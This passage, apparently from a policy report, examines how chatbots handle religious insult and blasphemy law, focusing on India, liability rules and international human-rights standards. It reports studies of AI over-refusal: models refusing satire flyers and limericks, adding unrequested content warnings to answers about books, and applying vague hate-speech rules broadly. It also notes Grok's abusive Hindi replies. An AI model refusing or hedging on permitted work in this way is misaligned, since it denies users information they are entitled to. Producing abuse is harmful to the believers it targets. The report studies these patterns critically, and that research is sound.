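Another 2026 study seems at first to contradict the Board's. Yu, Knox and Wang (2026), in *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, asked six models about 400 books. Half had drawn formal complaints in American schools or libraries, and the other half were comparable books without a recorded complaint. Each model received 17 prompts per book, for a total of 40,800 tests. The models refused 30 times (0.07%), and 27 of those refusals concerned books that had drawn complaints.

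The models added warnings instead of refusing, such as a note that a book contains adult themes. Warnings appeared in 44.6% of answers about the restricted books and 33.3% of answers about the others. The prompt's wording made a large difference. The gap widened to 19 percentage points when the prompt asked for an explanation, for a library catalogue, of why people had objected to a book, though a good answer to that prompt would mention the objectionable content anyway.

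Only 5% of the restricted books, about ten titles, had drawn complaints mainly over religion. The models mentioned religion about equally often for both groups, at 17.6% and 16.2%. The list reflects American disputes, which are mostly about sex, race, and gay and transgender characters, so it is a poor substitute for a list of books that offended Hindus, Sikhs or Muslims in India.

### Why the refusal rates differ

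| Test | What the models had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues | Give arguments or write posts on disputed subjects | Refused 0% to 47%, depending on the model |
| Greene and Shapiro, in Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues | Argue both sides of questions from the news | Refused none, but reversed up to 22% of posts |
| Oversight Board | Write flyers and limericks against the authorities | Refused 14% for permissive places and 34% for restrictive ones |
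| Yu and colleagues | Discuss existing books | Refused 0.07% and often added warnings |

Both teams in the last two rows tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the choice of model cannot explain the difference between their results. The model refused 59% of requests for flyers and limericks about restrictive places, but only 0.15% of questions about restricted books. The type of request is a much better explanation, because telling someone why parents objected to a novel means giving information about an existing text, while writing a protest flyer means producing a new, ready-to-use attack on a living person.

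The same difference probably matters for religion. A model may explain why many Muslims found a novel blasphemous but refuse to write a new passage like it. How often a model refuses to write satire is therefore a poor guide to how often it refuses to answer questions about religious history or help with a student's essay on blasphemy, and vice versa.

The teams also counted refusals differently. The Board counted a flattering limerick as a refusal, Greene and Shapiro recorded reversed posts separately, and Yu and colleagues used software that searched for set phrases. The software could miss an evasive answer, although it agreed with human checkers on 94% of a sample. These different methods may explain part of the gap between 0.15% and 59%, but hardly all of it.

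### Religions, languages and legal threats

No large published test appears to have used the same wording to ask several models to mock different religions. Atif and colleagues (2025), cited by Yu and colleagues, found that models' willingness to answer religious questions varied with the religious tradition, the company and the wording, but answering a question about a faith is very different from ridiculing it.

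A test of whether a chatbot mocks some religious figures more readily than others would need many repetitions. Suppose a chatbot refuses half of all requests for jokes about Ram and half of those about Muhammad. If a thousand people each ask for one joke about each figure, about 250 will get only the joke about Ram, and another 250 will get only the joke about Muhammad. Both groups will have screenshots that seem to prove bias, although the chatbot treats the two figures identically. Even five attempts per figure are too few, because a model that refuses 70% of the time will refuse all five about one time in six.

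The studies also did not test Indian languages. The Future of Free Speech and the Oversight Board tested only in English, and the books study used English prompts about books from American lists. A filter that works well in English could miss a slur in Hindi or block a harmless Tamil phrase. Grok's abusive replies in Hindi slang in 2025 made this a practical question for India, but they were isolated examples and do not show how often models produce such replies.

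The Oversight Board's researchers say that they cannot determine whether legal threats cause the refusals. A model might have learned from news reports that criticism of a king leads to arrest, its developer might have rewarded caution about politics in general, or a government might have asked for a restriction. The refusals by the two Chinese models suggest state control, but China regulates AI output far more closely than India does.

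Researchers could test whether government threats make models refuse more by sending the same prompts every week and comparing refusals before and after a threat with those of models from companies that received none. They could have done this around India's advisory of March 2024 and its notice to X in January 2026. Existing figures are too coarse to show such an effect. Google's refusal rate fell from 54% in February 2024 to 9% in the 2025 test, although the Indian ministry had put pressure on the company in between. The pressure may still have had an effect, because Google could have loosened its model on most subjects while tightening it on Indian ones.

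When a chatbot declines to joke about a prophet, an outsider usually cannot tell whether the reason is a government request, the company's own policy or the model's training. Company records would be better evidence. The Oversight Board wants AI companies to disclose government requests that affect what their models produce, and to tell users when a refusal is due to a legal restriction. Some social networks already publish figures on government removal requests.

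## Dividing responsibility and limiting state power

Users who maliciously post an insult to religion can already be punished in India and several other countries. If someone asks a chatbot an innocent question and it replies with an insult to religion, there may be nobody to punish. Companies, courts and scholars have suggested four ways to assign responsibility for AI outputs. Each also gives somebody power over what a model may produce, and a government that punishes religious insult can easily abuse that power.

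### Four ways to assign responsibility

During the Grok dispute of January 2026, X took the position that users should be responsible for outputs. A law firm writing on Mondaq leans towards the same view. It thinks that users who deliberately ask for blasphemous material may be liable, and that holding developers responsible for every unexpected result would be unreasonable, though they may share the blame if they neglect safeguards. The best reason for holding users responsible is that only they know whether a crude joke is for a comedy night, a thesis or a quarrel with the neighbours. But under this rule, nobody is responsible when a user asks who Ram was and gets abuse. The rule also encourages police to pursue the people who are easiest to find, such as those in Varanasi who had only reposted images.

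Others would treat the deployer as a publisher. The Hamburg court did so for Grok's account, and in the opinion article *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, Bhardwaj (2026) argues that American courts should hold the companies responsible for harm their chatbots cause. A deployer chooses to offer the chatbot to the public and can change its instructions within hours. Unlike a newspaper editor, however, a deployer cannot read millions of answers before the public sees them. If every insult could lead to a prosecution, the safest policy would be to refuse most questions about gods, prophets and scriptures.

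The publisher rule is also hard on a small deployer that rents its model from a large developer. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, the British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights (2026) complains that developers can pass liability on far too freely to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are worse placed to spot risks. The committee wants to give the duty to prevent harm to whoever is best able to prevent it. Its 20 recommendations include due diligence duties for developers, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. The committee focused mainly on discrimination, privacy and remedies for victims, so its reasoning applies better to abuse of believers than to jokes about gods.

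A third approach would shield both companies until somebody notifies them of unlawful output, much as safe harbour does for platforms. The column in ThePrint, by the director of a technology-policy think tank, proposes something close to this. Its proposal would protect companies whose safeguards a skilled user has defeated, and a court would decide whether content is unlawful. A judge could then distinguish a historian who asks for examples of hate speech from someone who uses a chatbot to stir up violence.

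Notice works well for a post, but less well for a chatbot that can write a similar joke the next day. To prevent similar jokes, the notice would have to describe a whole type of output, such as "insults to Ram", which would make it an order to filter a subject. Much also depends on who may give notice, because a court order made after a hearing is very different from a police officer's message through the Sahyog portal.

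The fourth approach makes companies liable only for unreasonable design. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley favour this for defamation. The approach suits generative AI because a company can control how often its model produces a type of output, even though it cannot predict each one. If tests showed that one in fifty of a model's answers about Islam contained abuse of Muslims, and a cheap fix would cut this to one in ten thousand, a company that ignored the fix would plainly be at fault.

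The same test works badly for religious insult. A judge would have to decide how much joking about a god is reasonable in a chatbot's output, and some believers would accept none. A design duty could then become a blasphemy law without the malice requirement that protects speakers under section 299 of the BNS.

The table tests each rule on three cases.

| Who answers | Private answer | Automated public reply | Openly released model |
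|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Leaves a gap if the user did not ask for the insult | Covers a user who provoked the reply, but not one who asked a neutral question | Works well, because the person running the model controls it |
| The deployer, as publisher | Encourages refusals on whole subjects | Fits best, because the reply comes from the deployer's own account | Adds little, because the deployer is often the user |
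| Developer and deployer, after notice | The user can report the answer, but the model may repeat it | Works for the post, less well for the next reply | Fails, because the developer cannot recall the model |
| Developer and deployer, for unreasonable design | Suits threats and abuse of believers, but not jokes | The same, with more reason for care because the reply is public | Covers only the developer's choices before release |

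No single rule handles all three cases, so it makes sense to combine several. Users should answer for what they deliberately post. A deployer should answer for its public account's posts once it knows about them. Design duties should cover threats, incitement and fake scenes of attacks, where people can broadly agree on what counts as a failure. The developer of an open model should answer only for the choices it made before release. Nobody would then be liable for an unintended insult in a private chat, which seems right.

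### India's Governance Guidelines and later proposals

The Indian government's fullest statement on liability is the non-binding India AI Governance Guidelines, which a committee appointed by the IT ministry completed in November 2025. The committee thought safe harbour would probably not cover many systems that generate or modify content. It recommended amending the IT Act to clarify how the law classifies AI systems, what obligations apply to them and how liability would work.

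The committee proposed "graded" liability, which depends on what a company does, how much risk it can anticipate and how much care it takes. This is closest to the design approach. A developer that tested a general-purpose model for abuse would have a fairly light burden, while a firm whose chatbot speaks to devotees as a god would have a heavier one.

The Guidelines also acknowledge that AI systems can cause harm despite reasonable precautions. They cite a central bank committee that called for tolerance of "first time/one-off aberrations" in finance. Applied to religion, this tolerance would spare a company whose chatbot told one offensive joke through random sampling. The Guidelines add that the rule of law is paramount. Their passage on liability does not mention intent, so graded liability suits fines and damages, for which carelessness can be enough, better than it suits section 299.

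Two of the committee's practical proposals would help with religious complaints. Companies would offer complaint channels in several languages, and a national database would collect reports of harm without the threat of penalties. The database could show how often chatbots abuse religious groups, which press reports cannot. But a company that reported such an output would want a guarantee that police could not use the report to open an FIR, and the committee cannot provide one through guidelines.

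In a chapter for Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, Mahapatra warned that the draft's voluntary commitments could weaken accountability. The final version still relies heavily on such commitments.

The committee saw no need for a separate AI law. By July 2026, the IT secretary, S. Krishnan, who had signed the foreword to the Guidelines, was saying that India might need one (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). *AI Safe Harbour Rules* reports that the government told Parliament later that month that it was still consulting on AI regulation.

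The digital rights group SFLC.in (2026) notes that the November talks about withdrawing safe harbour from some platforms also cover closer oversight and advance notice about products. A rule that companies notify the government before launching a model could resemble the permission requirement that the ministry dropped in March 2024, though giving notice is less demanding than getting permission.

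Parliament's IT committee has also taken up the subject. At an August 2026 hearing, mostly about fraud, it questioned Google, Meta and X, and its chairman, Nishikant Dubey, raised concerns about how Indian law treats intermediaries (Singh, *Panel turns heat on big tech*, 2026). The committee will review 17 subjects in 2026–27, including social media regulation, AI safety and deepfakes (Rediff, *Parliamentary Panel To Tackle Social Media, AI, Cybersecurity*, 2026). None of these discussions appears to have produced a draft law on who is responsible for a chatbot's output.

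### What international standards allow

The main international standard is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Article 19 protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information. States may restrict it only by law, and only where necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. Article 20 requires states to prohibit "advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred" that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. Because Article 19 covers seeking and receiving information, users have a right to seek answers from a chatbot even if the software has no right to speak.

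In General Comment 34 (2011), the United Nations Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the covenant, interpreted article 19 and found blasphemy laws incompatible with the covenant, except where the speech amounts to the incitement described in article 20. A state may not use such laws to punish criticism of religious leaders or comment on doctrine. It must also show a direct and immediate connection between the words and a specific threat. India's section 299 does not meet this standard because it requires malice but not a likelihood of disorder, and Pakistan's section 295-C falls much further short. The UN Secretary-General repeated in 2024 that blasphemy laws are incompatible with human rights, according to Humanists UK's *Choose human rights, not blasphemy laws* (2024).

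The UN committee's interpretation is clear and carries weight, but it does not bind national courts, and India, Malaysia and Austria have legal arguments against it. When India joined the covenant in 1979, it declared that it would apply the limits in article 19 in line with its own constitution. Malaysia has never joined. The European Court of Human Rights, which applies a different treaty, has accepted Austria's law against religious insult.

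The Rabat Plan of Action gives more detail on incitement. Experts adopted it in Morocco in 2012 at a meeting convened by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), which included the text in its *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013). The plan recommends repealing blasphemy laws and using criminal penalties only as a last resort. It also proposes six factors, all of which speech must satisfy to be serious enough to be a crime. The table applies them to a private chatbot answer that abuses Muslims, and to an AI-made image, posted by many accounts, that shows Muslims attacking a temple.

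| Factor | Private chatbot answer | Mass-posted image |
|---|---|---|
| Context: political and social tensions at the time | The company rarely knows the user's local situation | A court can look at events in the town on that date |
| Speaker: standing with the audience | No human speaker, though the user may trust the product | Often anonymous; a politician's repost may matter more than the original |
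| Intent: purpose, not carelessness or recklessness | Probably none at the company | May differ between the maker, the first poster and those who repost |
| Content and form: how provocative and direct it is | A court can judge the words as usual | Realism may make the image look like proof |
| Extent: reach, frequency and public nature | One reader, but others may get similar answers | Large and easy to count, though many views may come from a few accounts |
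| Likelihood: a reasonable probability of action against the group | Usually low | Higher if viewers live near the people shown |

Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt (2024) argue that extent is likely to be less of a concern in generative AI than on social media. General Comment 34 supports this view because it requires any restriction to take account of how the speech reaches people. But private answers can still expose many people to abuse in total. If five million people ask a chatbot about a festival and one answer in ten thousand contains abuse, five hundred people will read abuse. They read it separately, probably in different places, and are much less likely to form a crowd than five hundred people in one town who all see the same post. The company still has a fault to fix, but it is hard to call this incitement. The argument does not apply to Grok's public replies, which anyone can read.

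Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt add that generative AI does not change the other five factors as obviously. Their claim is less convincing for speaker and intent. The Rabat test lets a court consider an organisation's standing, so a judge could treat xAI as the speaker behind Grok's account. But a devotee who asks a chatbot that answers as Krishna for advice may give the answer an authority that the small firm behind the chatbot lacks.

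Intent is even harder to establish. The OHCHR text excludes negligence and recklessness because article 20 covers advocacy and incitement, not merely circulating material. So a company that knew its filters were poor would not meet the test unless someone there intended to stir up hatred. People who repost an image out of alarm or curiosity would not meet it either. By this standard, the police in Varanasi would have needed evidence of each reposter's purpose.

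### How governments could misuse these powers

The Rabat Plan describes a pervasive pattern of selective enforcement, in which authorities leave real incitement unpunished while using vague laws to persecute minorities. The record of the Indian police cases is incomplete, but it gives some reason for the same concern, because several cases were over criticism of the authorities and none is known to be over an image that demeans Muslims. A new power to punish AI-made insults might therefore give minorities little protection.

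Governments can also push companies to filter content in advance. In the chapter for Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, Mahapatra argues that India's removal duties already have this effect on online platforms. A filter inside a chatbot is harder to challenge than the deletion of a post, which the post's author may notice and object to. A blocked answer leaves no post to restore, and the user may not know that a government was involved.

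Some of this caution comes from companies rather than governments. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt reviewed the policies of six chatbot companies in 2024 and found that none precisely defined which groups its hate speech rules protected. The policies seemed even more restrictive than those of social networks. A company with such a vague rule can easily satisfy an official who wants less criticism of a religion by applying the rule more strictly, without changing its policy.

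The loss would fall heavily on people whose work involves offensive material. A scholar translating a medieval attack on Islam needs the insults translated accurately. A Hindu reformer might want a sharp satire of priests who exclude lower castes, and a former believer might want help explaining why a doctrine seems cruel. Believers who disagree with their clergy also have a lot to lose, because according to the OHCHR text, open debate is the best way to test whether an interpretation of a religion is faithful to its original values. Judging by the tests of refusals, new writing is probably at greater risk than research.

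One country's restrictions can also spread to others. A deployer can apply a filter only to users in India, but if the developer retrains the model to avoid jokes about a prophet, a student in Manchester can't get them either. The Oversight Board's test suggests that political criticism may already be restricted across borders in a similar way, whatever the cause. A company that wants to avoid trouble in its largest markets has a commercial reason to apply one cautious rule to everybody.

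### The case for regulation

There are also good arguments for regulation, because image generators have made religious propaganda much easier to produce. A realistic picture of a mob destroying a shrine once required actors or editing skills, but a user can now make dozens of versions in an afternoon and post each from a different account. Police cannot find every account, and an order to remove one image does not cover the next. Requiring generators to block deceptive scenes of attacks could reduce the supply, and few people have a lawful need for fake news footage. Film-makers do need such scenes, but they can accept a label on them.

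The risk of riots is serious even though the evidence about AI is limited. The Rabat test allows a state to intervene before violence occurs if the speech would probably lead people to act against a group. A false video of a burned temple might meet that standard in an already tense town, and a court can judge this from local events without waiting for research on the average effect of such videos.

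Minorities also suffer harm when no riot occurs. A sexualised image of Muslim women can humiliate them and discourage them from taking part in public life. According to the OHCHR text, victims of incitement often lack legal help or do not trust the courts. Leaving the matter to platforms has not worked well either, since they removed almost none of the AI images that researchers in India reported.

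These arguments support rules against incitement, threats and fake scenes of violence much more strongly than they support religious insult offences. A joke about Vishnu does not deceive anyone or incite violence. It may cause real distress, but the person offended can close the chat, complain to the company or answer the joke.

### Which safeguards would help

The most familiar safeguard is to require a judge's order before removal, so that the decision isn't made by the ministry or police force that wants the material removed. A judge's approval is not enough by itself, since judges in Turkey have approved large numbers of blocking requests without applying the Constitutional Court's test. A useful order would identify the output, explain the threat and give the company or author a chance to respond. In an emergency, an official could order removal first, provided the order lapsed unless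 a judge confirmed it within a day or two.

Publishing the reasons for government removal notices would probably improve matters with less effort than any other safeguard. India's advisory of December 2026 asks platforms to share removal notices with affected users, which is a good start, but the public would still not see how often officials cite hurt religious feelings or whose feelings they protect. Mahapatra recommends that the law require disclosure of the criteria for removal. Parliament's IT committee has so far directed most of its demands for openness at companies. According to Singh, it complained that one platform had banned more than 7.2 million Indian accounts in a month without explaining why. After Facebook temporarily removed a post by the prime minister, Dubey asked for public explanations of such decisions. People whose posts are removed after a government notice have just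 as good a claim to an explanation.

Mahapatra wants users to have a right to contest removals, along with independent oversight of high-risk uses of AI. Appeals work best when there is a post to restore. If a prompt is refused, the company would first have to tell the user that a legal restriction was the reason. The complaint channels proposed in the Guidelines could accept objections to unjustified refusals as well as to offensive answers, so that companies don't hear mainly from people who want more filtering.

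Narrow intent rules protect speakers from prison. The Carter Center quotes the UN's special rapporteur on free expression, who urges states to define prohibited speech strictly and avoid criminalising it except in the gravest cases. India already requires malice for section 299, and it could go further by removing the option in section 353 to convict someone because enmity was merely likely. But intent rules do little during an investigation, when police may arrest first and look for malice later, and they do not limit blocking orders at all, so judicial control is also needed.

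Country-specific limits keep one state's rules from spreading to users elsewhere. An Indian order would apply only to users in India, and the deployer would carry it out with a filter, without changing the model. X did something similar when it hid some of Grok's posts only from users in Turkey. This approach leaves people who live under a bad law with less information than everyone else, and users can get around it with a virtual private network, but it is better than retraining a model for the whole world. General Comment 34 says that restrictions should normally target specific content, and it rejects generic bans on sites and systems. By that standard, Pakistan should not have blocked all of Wikipedia over a few pages.

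The Indian proposal to make the IT ministry's advisories binding would weaken several of these protections. It also covers codes of practice and guidelines, according to Hindustan Times, so on a broad reading it could make voluntary AI guidance compulsory without a vote in Parliament. The United Nations committee says a law must not give officials unfettered discretion to restrict speech. If the ministry adopts the rule, the rule should at least exclude demands to filter lawful speech and let companies challenge an advisory before a judge.
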